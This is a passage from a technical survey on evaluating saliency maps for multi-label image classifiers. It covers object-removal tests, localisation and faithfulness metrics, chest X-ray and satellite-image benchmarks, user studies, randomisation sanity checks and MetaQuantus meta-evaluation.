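2. **Make the four images in the table**: both objects, each object alone, and neither. Use several fills, and widen the outline slightly so that a rider-shaped hole doesn't give the rider away.
3. **Record the target label's logit on each image.** The logit still shows a change when the probability is close to 1.
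4. **Repeat the removal on a control region**: a background area of the same size and shape. This shows how much of the fall comes from damaging the picture.
5. **Compare the effect with the map.** The effect of the rider is the fall in the "horse" logit when he disappears, minus the fall for the control region.

| Saliency on the rider | Removing the rider lowers the "horse" score | Removing the rider has no effect, with or without the horse |
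|---|---|---|
| High | The classifier relies on context, and the map is right to show it | The map leaks |
| Low | The map misses a context cue | The map and the classifier agree |

The third and fourth images are needed for classifiers like C. Removing only the rider leaves C's score at 0.95, as it does for A, so the map would look as if it leaked. But removing the rider after the horse lowers C's score from 0.95 to 0.05. A map meant to show all the evidence should therefore mark him, while a map of the smallest sufficient region could leave him out. If the score rises when the rider is removed, he was evidence against the horse and should have a negative value in a signed map.

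This test would settle several cases in the literature that rest on judgement by eye. Stalder and colleagues show a photograph of a train in which every method marks part of the tracks, and conclude that the classifier probably learned to use tracks. In another photograph, their explainer marks some bars below a horse, but the four established methods they show do not. Stalder and colleagues judge their explainer's map imprecise, while admitting that the classifier may have connected the bars with horses. Agreement between methods is reasonable evidence, but methods can share a weakness, and the one that disagrees can be right. Painting out the tracks and the bars would show whether the classifier uses them, and would take only a few runs of the classifier.

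*Semantic-Aware Representation Learning via Conditional Transport for Multi-Label Image Classification* compares its own maps with those of an earlier model, SGRE. In a living room, SGRE's map for "sofa" also covers a lamp and a pillow on the floor, which the paper calls an error. But lamps and pillows are typical of rooms with sofas, so SGRE may well have used them to predict "sofa". The two sets of maps also come from different classifiers, so both could be accurate. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce" masks for an ice-cream sundae look different. Recording each label's score under the other label's mask would measure how specific each mask is to its own label.

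Because the removal test does not use the maps, an evaluator needs to run it only once per classifier. The test scores all labels, so the evaluator can use the results to make a table of how much removing each kind of object lowers the score of every other label. The evaluator can then calculate ADO and ARO only for pairs of labels that hardly affect each other, where a good map does leave out the other object. For the remaining pairs, such as tables and chairs, it is better to check whether the amount of saliency on the other object matches that object's effect on the score.

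The table would also show whether changes in training make a classifier rely less on context. David and colleagues found that MinMax-CAM's maps can fail when the network uses the same cues for two labels, as in a VOC photograph with chairs and a television. They therefore trained classifiers with the final weights multiplied by their own softmax across the labels, so that each feature map contributes mainly to one label. The classification $F_1$ score rose from 84.26% to 85.85% on VOC 2007 and fell from 75.64% to 74.23% on COCO. If this had separated the labels, ordinary CAM should have done better on ADO, but it improved only on VOC 2007, from 32.73% to 37.30%, and got worse on the other three datasets. The separate weights may not have removed the shared evidence, because a single feature map can respond to both chairs and televisions.

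The same check would suit the X-ray classifiers that Faruqui and Dubey trained with a penalty on misplaced saliency. The penalty compares each map only with the boxes for its own abnormality, because pooling all the boxes would reward a map for marking the wrong disease. But the penalty may change only the Grad-CAM maps, while the network relies on a second abnormality as much as before. The removal test could settle this by covering the second abnormality and checking whether the score for the first falls less in the network trained with the penalty than in the one trained without it.

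## Comparing maps with object annotations and with people's judgements

An evaluator can also compare the maps directly with the outlines needed to paint a rider out of a photograph. This takes no extra runs of the classifier, which helps explain why localisation scores are so common.

### Scoring a map against an outline

Let $G$ be the annotated region of the target label's object and $a$ the share of the image that it covers. Researchers mainly use five scores:

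- The *pointing game* uses only the pixel with the highest saliency. The map scores a hit if this pixel lies inside $G$ or, in many implementations, within 15 pixels of it. The result is the share of hits for each label, averaged over labels.
- The *energy pointing game* is the share of the map's positive saliency that lies inside $G$, the same formula as in the grid pointing game.
- *Overlap*, or intersection over union, cuts the map off at a threshold and divides the area shared with $G$ by the area that either of them covers.
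- *Top-K intersection* is the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside $G$.
- *Relevance rank accuracy* is the same share with $K$ set to the number of pixels in $G$.

The same map can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 equal cells, with a horse filling 20 and its rider filling 10. The map for the label "horse" assigns 1 to four cells of the horse's head, 0.5 to eight cells of the rider, and 0 to the rest.

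| Score | Example map | What it rewards | If the label fills the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | One peak in the right place | Every map scores 1 |
| Energy pointing game | 0.50 | Little saliency outside the object | Every map scores 1 |
| Overlap, cut off at 0.25 | 0.14 | Covering the whole object and nothing else | Larger maps score higher |
| Top-K intersection, $K=4$ | 1 | The strongest pixels in the right place | Every map scores 1 |
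| Relevance rank accuracy | about 0.27 | Ranking the whole object above everything else | Every map scores 1 |

The last column matters most for satellite images. If farmland covers 80% of a scene, a random map has an expected score of 0.8 on every metric except overlap. Klotz and colleagues, who use top-K intersection and relevance rank accuracy, consider localisation metrics unreliable for labels that cover a large area. Evaluators can rescale these scores to $(\text{score}-a)/(1-a)$, which gives a random map 0 and a perfect one 1, but no correction works when $a=1$. Very small objects cause the opposite problem for top-K intersection. If $K$ is 1,000 and a bottle covers 250 pixels, a perfect map scores only 0.25.

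For the pointing game, researchers often report separate results for a "difficult" subset of images in which the target label's boxes cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other label is present. A dot in the centre scores many hits on ordinary photographs, and this subset excludes most of those easy hits. The score on this subset should be the main result for a multi-label classifier. The tolerance needs care here, because accepting points within 15 pixels of a 10 by 10 pixel bottle makes the target area 14 times as large as the bottle, and the target may then include part of the person holding it.

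Large benchmarks rarely include images with more than one label. *Saliency-Bench*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), collects eight annotated datasets, all of them binary or multi-class. To build the gender dataset, Zhang and colleagues removed photographs that showed several people. Three other datasets use the outline of the foreground in place of a human explanation. A method that only finds the foreground would do well on those three, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

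### When localisation can stand in for faithfulness

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) gives three possible causes of a bad localisation score when a classifier labels X-rays perfectly. The classifier may rely on the wrong region and the map may show this correctly, as intended. The classifier may rely on the right region but the map may be wrong, in which case a hospital might reject a good classifier. Or the classifier may rely on the wrong region and the map may also be wrong. The score does not distinguish these cases, so Saporta and colleagues advise against using saliency maps to judge which regions a classifier relies on.

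A good score is ambiguous too, since a method can mark plausible anatomy without consulting the classifier at all.

Defenders of localisation scores reply that the scores are a usable proxy if the classifier is well trained. They argue that most of the evidence for a horse is in the horse, so a map that misses the horse is probably wrong. This argument is sensible when removing the surroundings barely changes the classifier's score, which an evaluator can check. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' outlines rose with the classifier's confidence for all ten findings they studied. Part of that relationship probably comes from including wrong predictions in the analysis, for which no overlap is possible.

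But high accuracy is not enough to justify the proxy. Their classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured localisation and faithfulness for the same maps. Localisation here is the share of radiologists' boxes that the map's own box overlaps by at least 0.1, averaged over eight findings. To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's mean colour, recorded the change in the score, and computed the rank correlation with the map. These are the results for a DenseNet-121:

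| Map | Localisation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.484 | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.205 |
| PACE | 0.598 | 0.154 |

The two orders are exactly opposite. PACE, Qiu's own method, multiplies the CAM map by a second map that shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. The network behind this second map was trained without disease labels and has no connection to the classifier, so the map can help find the disease but can't help describe what the classifier did. Qiu therefore calls PACE a localizer and not an explanation of the model.

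The faithfulness scores depend on occlusion, which has its own weaknesses, and all three correlations are low. Still, the result suggests that the proxy is easier to defend when comparing methods that use only the classifier's own signals than when a method has another source of information about where objects are. Trained explainers and methods that prefer smooth, object-shaped masks can both score higher for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

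### Images in which the right region is known

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by building images or networks for which they know the relevant region. The grid pointing game only partly solves the problem, because the classifier takes every cell as input. Rao and colleagues therefore also built a disconnected version, in which each cell passes through the network separately and the output for the target label is connected to only one cell. Any saliency in the other cells is then an error. In an intermediate version, the cells share the convolutional layers and only the classification layers are separate, so neighbouring cells can still influence each other near their borders.

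Gradient maps, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients automatically pass the fully disconnected test. The gradient is exactly zero in a cell with no connection to the output, so these methods cannot highlight it.

Grad-CAM can fail because it averages gradients over all positions. Suppose a feature map responds equally to manes in two cells, but only the first cell is connected to the "horse" output. The gradient is positive in the first cell and zero in the second, but Grad-CAM applies their positive average to both. Half of the saliency then falls in a cell that had no influence on the output. This error does not arise in networks that pool each feature map before a single linear layer, because the gradient there is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing.

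*Planted features* let the evaluator control the evidence while leaving the network as it is. The evaluator assigns the label "horse" to training images at random and adds a small red square to every image that has it. Nothing else predicts the label, so a classifier that does better than chance on new images must be using the square. In a multi-label version, the evaluator could also assign "person" independently of "horse" and add a blue square to every image labelled "person". A "horse" map that marks the blue square would be wrong. Two red squares in one picture would imitate the two horses, and a label that either colour can trigger would imitate a context cue.

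Even here, a correct map exists only for images that contain a square. In images without one, the evidence against "horse" is the square's absence, which no pixel represents.

These tests may not carry over fully to real photographs. Grid cells are equal in size and have clear borders, whereas a rider overlaps the horse and usually appears with one. A planted square is small, sharp and always looks the same, so the network may detect it in its first few layers. Gairola and colleagues also found that the grid score can change when only the training loss does. A method that marks a disconnected cell or misses the only informative square has a serious fault. A method that passes may still fail to separate the horse from the rider, so it also needs the cross-label tests on photographs that contain both.

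### A segmentation table with trivial masks

Stalder and colleagues compared six methods with annotators' outlines on 210 images from VOC and 1,000 from COCO. They also included constant masks and the outlines themselves. These are the results for VGG-16. *Accuracy* is 100% minus the average difference between mask and outline. Lower values of the saliency metric are better.

| Mask | VOC accuracy | VOC overlap | VOC saliency metric | COCO accuracy | COCO overlap | COCO saliency metric |
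|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.29 | 0 | −0.85 | **70.39** | 0 | −0.10 |
| All ones | 33.71 | **33.71** | 0.15 | 29.61 | 29.61 | 0.72 |
| Annotators' outlines | 100 | 100 | **−0.98** | 100 | 100 | **−0.38** |
| Grad-CAM | 70.53 | 28.78 | −1.41 | 66.31 | 25.63 | −0.67 |
| RISE | 56.98 | 28.62 | −0.82 | 52.35 | 25.50 | −0.31 |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.91 | 34.95 | −0.77 | 57.01 | 29.23 | −0.13 |
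| iGOS++ | 70.17 | 24.05 | −1.88 | 68.70 | 20.35 | −1.12 |
| Explainer with Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 59.63 | 39.94 | −0.31 | 39.18 | 31.16 | 0.65 |
| Trained explainer | 74.60 | 38.04 | −1.32 | 69.90 | 31.59 | −0.51 |

The labelled objects cover 29.61% of the average COCO image, so a mask that marks nothing is correct for the other 70.39%. Every method in the table scores lower than this, including the trained explainer at 69.90%. With a ResNet-50, the best method on COCO reached 69.57%, which is also below the empty mask's score.

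The all-ones mask's overlap score equals the objects' share of the image. On VOC this is 33.71%, higher than the scores of Grad-CAM, RISE and iGOS++. On COCO with the ResNet-50, the all-ones mask also scored higher than the trained explainer (29.61% against 27.42%). Soft maps are also at a disadvantage because Stalder and colleagues compute overlap without a threshold. A map that covers the object exactly, but with a value of 0.5 throughout, gets an overlap of 50%. Some of Grad-CAM's lower score may therefore come from its gradual values rather than their position.

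The saliency metric, which gives better scores to small masks, ranks three methods above the annotators' outlines on both datasets. On VOC, even the empty mask scores better than RISE, extremal perturbations and the explainer with Dabkowski and Gal's loss.

The metric has another weakness when an image has several labels, because it adds up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose a horse and a rider each cover a tenth of the image. A mask of both keeps each probability at 0.95 and scores $\ln 0.2-\ln 1.9\approx-2.25$. A mask of the horse alone lowers "person" to 0.05 but gets a better (lower) score, $\ln 0.1-\ln 1.0\approx-2.30$, even though it leaves out the rider.

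Stalder and colleagues know that some of their metrics favour small masks and others large ones, and that a map should cover only the parts of an object that matter to the classifier. Their defence is that they use the metrics together.

The table partly supports them. Each constant mask does badly on at least one metric, so using the metrics together reveals extreme masks that could go undetected with only one. The combination also gives a clear result when one method wins on every metric. For example, with VGG-16, the trained explainer beats RISE and extremal perturbations on all three metrics and both datasets.

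The combination can't rank methods when the metrics conflict. On COCO with the ResNet-50, the metrics again conflict over iGOS++, while the trained explainer comes third on all three. An average would hide such conflicts, and the result would depend on which metrics were included. Stalder and colleagues report a fourth metric, mean absolute error, but on VOC it is exactly 100 minus the accuracy, so including it would count accuracy twice.

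### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Medical studies can also have a second group of experts annotate the images, which shows how well a person does on the same task as the saliency maps. Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on multi-label classifiers of CheXpert X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

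Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of method and network. Its average overlap was about a quarter below that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower than theirs. The gap was largest for lung lesions, which are small. Maps also did worse on findings with long or irregular shapes. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, while the X-rays are usually about 2,000 pixels wide.

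Radiologists do not agree perfectly either. The second group of radiologists had its best average overlap with the reference, 0.72, on enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than this group did on two of the ten findings. Saporta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores. In one of their examples, a map had an overlap of only 0.078, but its peak was in the right place.

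These comparisons include only findings that the classifier detected correctly. This keeps the classifier's mistakes from affecting the measured quality of the maps, but it leaves out the cases where a doctor would most need a warning.

Qiu asked how much of such a score comes from knowing where diseases usually are. He moved the box drawn around each map's strongest region to a shifted position, a random position or the centre, keeping its size the same. He required each map to score higher than the best of these controls. On ChestX-ray14, a public collection with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, a fixed box found every enlarged heart under the loosest criterion. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the controls on only two to four of the other seven findings.

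It is possible to pass this test. When Qiu applied it to radiologists' boxes on CheXpert images, the boxes beat their controls on four to seven of the seven or eight testable findings, depending on how he drew the boxes and which group of radiologists he used as the reference.

Box size alone can also determine the result of a comparison. CAM's boxes were typically 5.92 times as large as the annotated ones. A box of that size cannot have an overlap above $1/5.92\approx0.17$, however well it is centred. Grad-CAM's boxes were only 2.80 times as large, although the two maps should have the same positive values on these networks. The likely reason is the cut-off, which Qiu set halfway between each map's lowest and highest values. If a CAM map runs from −4 to 4, the cut-off is 0. Grad-CAM removes the negative values, so its cut-off is 2 and its box is smaller. With a shared cut-off rule, Grad-CAM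 found 57% of all the annotated boxes and CAM found 53%. When Qiu chose cut-offs that gave boxes of similar size, both found between 58% and 59%.

The rule for turning a map into a box matters even more for scattered maps. PACE leads when the box surrounds the largest connected region above the cut-off, but falls behind CAM and Grad-CAM when the box surrounds everything above the cut-off or the region that contains the peak. An evaluation that uses boxes has to report the cut-off, the rule and the typical box size.

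Better localisation would be useful if it helped doctors spot a classifier's mistakes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two multi-label networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists.

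They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and whether this separated correct positive predictions from false alarms. For the DenseNet-121 at the training hospital, a correct prediction had a more concentrated map than a false alarm 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. In Hanoi the figure was 62%, compared with 69% for the classifier's own confidence. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence and was calibrated at the training hospital never improved the figure by more than about one percentage point, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse.

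A false alarm usually has a plausible map because something in the chest caused it. Measuring how concentrated a map is on the chest is coarse, though, because a map on the wrong lung still counts as fully concentrated. It might be better to measure whether each finding's map lies where that disease usually occurs.

### What people learn from the maps

Whether maps help people is a separate question. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, using a multi-label VGG-16 classifier trained on Pascal VOC. They asked 64 participants with technical backgrounds to predict whether the network would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others.

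For each of these photographs, participants saw 12 similar training images and the network's prediction for each. The network had correctly recognised the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself. Independently of this, half saw the network's scores for the ten highest-scoring labels.

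Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without 55.1% ($p=0.045$). The scores had no significant effect, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people felt. The benefit of the maps is small, and the task makes it look larger than it is. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (six correctly, four wrongly), so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did not know how often the network reported the animal, but their lower accuracy shows how little they had learned about the network.

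The paper gives two sets of figures for the network's errors. In the results section, participants were right about 36.7% of missed animals and 46.9% of false alarms. In the conclusion, the figures are 43.8% and 49.2%. Both fit the overall averages if the first pair covers everyone and the second only the people who saw maps. The remaining values then follow:

| What the network did | Right without maps | Right with maps |
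|---|---|---|
| Recognised the animal | 79% | 80% |
| Missed the animal | 30% | 44% |
| Reported an absent animal | 45% | 49% |

On this reading, most of the benefit came from the missed animals. That is surprising, because Alqaraawi and colleagues considered the maps of missed examples, which highlight very little, almost useless. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about separate kinds of error, since they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

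The maps changed what people paid attention to. With maps, 84% of the features participants listed as ones they thought the network used were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without maps. Participants with maps mentioned background and colour less often, which could be harmful if the network relies on those features.

The newer *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they saw the same images both times, so practice and memory could explain some of the gain. The maps may also have revealed the network's prediction, which can help even if the highlighted region is uninformative. Chapagai and colleagues cite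 a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

None of these studies shows whether people benefit from having the right map for each label. Testing this would require a third group that sees the map for another label in the same image, such as the rider's map presented as the horse's. If this group predicted the network's output for "horse" as well as the group with the correct map, the benefit would come from drawing attention to the foreground, and an outline of both objects would serve as well as a saliency map.

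## Checking the metrics and reporting a ranking

On real photographs nobody knows the correct saliency map, so researchers cannot measure how far a metric's score is from the truth. They can only check whether the metric behaves as a sound one should. There are four usual checks:

- Does it rank the methods in a similar order on different images?
- Does it agree with other metrics that aim at the same property?
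- Does it give real methods better scores than trivial maps?
- Do its scores change when someone disrupts the classifier?

### Agreement between images and between metrics

To measure agreement across images, the evaluator ranks the $n$ methods on each image and averages each method's ranks. Kendall's $W$ summarises the result:

$$W=\frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\bar r_j-\frac{n+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

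Here $\bar r_j$ is the average rank of method $j$. $W$ is 1 if every image gives the same order and 0 if all methods have the same average rank. Three methods with average ranks of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have a $W$ of only 0.01, so their overall order barely helps predict their order on the next image. $W$ can be low even when the metric is reliable, since one method may really be better for horses and another for bottles.

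In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three trivial maps, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On VGG-16, the faithfulness metrics gave all nine methods very similar average ranks, which means the order of the methods largely differed from image to image.

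They used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare two metrics. Without ties, $\tau$ is the share of method pairs that both metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.97 means that the metrics order only one pair differently.

| Pair of metrics | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and Complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
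| Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Parameter randomisation and random logit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

Sparseness and Complexity both measure how concentrated a map is; Sparseness uses the Gini coefficient and Complexity uses entropy. The two sensitivity metrics both measure how much a map changes when a little noise is added to the image. Reporting both metrics from either pair in a table effectively counts the same result twice.

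No pair of faithfulness metrics had a significant correlation on all three combinations of network and dataset. Some disagreement is legitimate because the metrics test different claims. But Stassin and colleagues also compared each metric with itself under four fill values, and for the deletion test $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2. Sensitivity to the fill value can therefore also lower the correlation between metrics. For selectivity, which removes whole patches instead of single pixels, $\tau$ stayed above 0.85.

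Trivial maps can inflate these correlations. If two metrics both put the three trivial maps last and otherwise agree only by chance, their expected $\tau$ is 27/66, or 0.41. An evaluator should therefore also compute $\tau$ for the real methods alone.

### Trivial maps as a test of the metric

A faithfulness metric should rank all three trivial maps (random values, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image) near the bottom, but no metric did so on every network and dataset. With a ResNet-50, the deletion test and Selectivity both gave the random map a good rank. One of the metrics that restore pixels in order of increasing saliency ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

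On other kinds of metric, a trivial map can score well without the metric being at fault. The central blob never changes, so it is perfectly stable under noise. A random map changes completely whenever the label or the network does, so it scores very well on tests that reward such changes. Stability and sensitivity to the label are therefore useful only in a map that also passes a faithfulness test.

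### Randomising the classifier's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, the evaluator makes a new map and compares it to the original, usually using SSIM, as in the random-logit test. A map that stays the same whatever the weights are cannot explain what the network has learned.

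Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept this reasoning but object to ranking methods by *how much* their maps change. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a removal test that replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones.

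Noise explains part of this conflict. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two independent random maps have a covariance of about zero, so they get an excellent score here too. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy too, and they benefit in the same way.

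The other part of the explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass unmarked before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives ten strong activations and ten weak ones, with each strong one at least ten times as large as any weak one. A theorem in the paper shows that if random weights give the strong group a positive total, the probability that the weak group's total matches or exceeds it is at most about 3%. So a horse that strongly activates the lower layers will probably still stand out in the map.

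Randomising a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carry the signal past it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have remained similar too. They also report earlier findings that Integrated Gradients fails the randomisation test only when the evaluator discards the signs of the map, and that some methods fail because of the task chosen for the test.

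They acknowledge that the removal test, their own standard of comparison, also has weaknesses. These weaken the claim that LRP is better than gradients, but not the argument about noise, which does not depend on any removal test. The randomisation test is therefore best used as a yes-or-no check for maps that ignore the network. It helps to report the change in the logits alongside the change in the map.

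With a multi-label classifier, the evaluator can make the check more specific by randomising only the final weights for "horse". The "horse" map should then change, while the "person" map should stay the same, because the "person" logit has not changed.

### MetaQuantus

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, software that uses disruption to test the metrics themselves. It adds noise to the image or multiplies the network's weights by random factors, then checks a metric for two properties. The metric has *noise resilience* if its scores hardly change when the disruption is too small to alter the classifier's prediction, and *adversary reactivity* if they do change when the disruption is large enough to alter it.

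For each kind of disturbance, MetaQuantus makes two measurements. One compares the metric's scores on all images before and after the disturbance with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and averages the p-value over several repetitions. A high average $P$ means that the test found little systematic change. The other, $U$, looks at each method on each image. After a minor disturbance, $U$ is the share of cases in which a method keeps its rank. After a disruptive one, it is the share in which the method's score gets worse. The combined consistency score is

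$$\mathrm{MC}=\tfrac14\big[P_{\text{minor}}+(1-P_{\text{disruptive}})+U_{\text{minor}}+U_{\text{disruptive}}\big]$$

A perfect metric has a consistency of 1, but a useless one still scores above 0. Hedström and colleagues built a fake metric that always returns the same scores. Its four terms are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so its consistency is 0.5. A second fake metric, which returns unrelated random numbers, has a consistency of about 0.31.

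Using p-values also makes a score of 1 unrealistic for most metrics. If a minor disturbance causes only random fluctuations, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A very good metric with some randomness would then score about 0.875. The p-value also depends on the number of images, since with enough of them even a tiny systematic shift gives a p-value near zero.

The separate terms are more informative than their average. In a test with three saliency methods on ImageNet, the deletion test kept a method's rank in about 71% of cases after a minor disturbance. Faithfulness correlation did so in 33% to 34% of cases, and chance would give one third, so its ranking on a single image was no more stable than a random one. Like the fake metric with constant scores, the pointing game scored exactly 1, 0, 1 and 0 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when the network's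 weights were disturbed. The boxes around the digits cover about 35% of the image, so even a poor map easily gets a hit.

For multi-label classifiers, Hedström and colleagues propose comparing the complete list of yes-or-no predictions before and after the disturbance. But a disturbance that changes only the prediction for "person" would then count as disruptive, although the "horse" map may have no reason to change. It would be better to define a disruption as a change in the target label's own prediction.

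### Ten metrics on satellite images

The most relevant study here is by Klotz and colleagues, because they ran MetaQuantus on multi-label classifiers. They compared Occlusion, LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM on BigEarthNet, the multi-label version of DeepGlobe, and a multi-label version of Five Billion Pixels, a collection of satellite images of China with 24 classes. They measured the metrics' consistency on 512 images and the methods' scores on 1,024 images per dataset. The table gives the average consistency over the three datasets.

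| Metric | What it measures | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in the map relative to a slight change in the image | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Average change in the map under slight noise | 0.68 |
| Parameter randomisation | Rise in the map's complexity when all weights are random | 0.68 |
| Complexity | Entropy of the map | 0.63 |
| IROF | Faithfulness, by removing segments | 0.60 |
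| Random logit | Difference between the maps for two labels | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | Concentration of the map | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Faithfulness, by correlation | 0.56 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Localisation | 0.52 |
| Top-K intersection | Localisation | 0.51 |

The two localisation metrics score barely above 0.5, the score of a metric whose value never changes. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to images filled entirely by one land-cover class.

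IROF was also tested with different settings, but only on BigEarthNet. When the most relevant segments were removed first, consistency was 0.64 with the mean colour as fill, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with a uniform fill. When the least relevant segments were removed first, it was 0.75 with the mean colour. Reversing the order made a larger difference than changing the fill, although removing the least relevant segments first was tested only with the mean colour.

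One of their explanations seems to be wrong. For IROF on BigEarthNet, they report 1.0 for the term that compares scores before and after a disruption, and conclude that the scores did not change. But MetaQuantus reverses this term, so 1.0 means a very clear change, and they read it that way for the localisation metrics. IROF scores also got worse in only 1% of cases. Together, the two values suggest that the scores changed in the wrong direction. A wrong setting for whether high or low IROF scores are good would produce the same pattern, so anyone repeating the test should check that setting first.

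The random map provides a baseline for judging the methods' scores. Each cell below lists the random map's score, then the best real method's score. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Metric | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IROF | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.62 |
| Top-K intersection | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.48 |
| Parameter randomisation | 0.26 / 0.67 | 0.36 / 0.66 | 0.17 / 0.69 |
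| Average sensitivity | 0.85 / 0.88 | **0.84** / 0.69 | **0.85** / 0.75 |
| Random logit | **0.96** / 0.81 | **0.97** / 0.83 | **0.98** / 0.73 |

On BigEarthNet, the best method beats a map of random numbers by only 0.03 on top-K intersection, so the order of the five methods on this metric means very little. The random map also scores best on average sensitivity on two datasets. Stassin and colleagues found the opposite: random maps did badly on this metric, as expected, because they change every time. Scaling may explain the conflict. The metric divides the change in the map by the size of the *image*, so a method whose maps contain large numbers looks unstable unless the evaluator rescales them.

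Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it has the best average both over all ten metrics and over the most consistent metric of each kind. These averages combine properties that users may value very differently. On faithfulness alone, Occlusion had the best Faithfulness Estimate, at 0.73, while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for first on IROF, at 0.61. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, by Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), similarly found that no method was best on every metric, but that Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most.

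### Consistency is not validity

MetaQuantus can give a high score to a metric that is consistent but wrong. For example, a metric could ignore the saliency map and return the classifier's probability for the label it originally predicted. All methods would tie on every image, so their ranks would never change. After a disruption the probability would nearly always fall, so both terms for reactivity would be close to 1. The combined score would be at least about 0.75, whatever the remaining term is. The best of the ten real metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested on ImageNet scored 0.698.

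The local Lipschitz estimate may be an example of a consistent but misleading metric. It was the most consistent metric on satellite images, but Stassin and colleagues found that it ranked the edge detector among the best methods. They therefore prefer maximum or average sensitivity.

Hedström et al. and Klotz et al. both warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. Even so, the satellite study's first guideline is to use robustness and randomisation metrics because they are reliable. This is good advice for checking whether maps are stable or depend on the network, but not for checking whether they are faithful, since random numbers can score best on both kinds of metric. A low consistency score is a good reason to distrust a metric, but a metric with a high score may still be invalid. Evidence of validity has to come from cases with a known answer, such as the planted features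 and disconnected grids described earlier.

### Different averages, different winners

Once the evaluator trusts a metric, the way of averaging can still decide which method comes first. Suppose a test set contains 900 maps for "person" and 100 for "bottle", and two methods get these scores, where higher is better:

| Method | Person (900 maps) | Bottle (100 maps) | Average over maps | Average over labels |
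|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.750** | 0.550 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.735 | **0.675** |

Method A scores higher on average if every map counts equally, and B scores higher if every label does. Both averages are valid. The average over maps is the expected score of a map drawn at random from this collection, and the average over labels is the expected score for a label drawn at random. In this example, A leads on the average over maps when "person" accounts for more than 86% of them, so a collection with enough additional bottles would reverse the ranking with the same methods.

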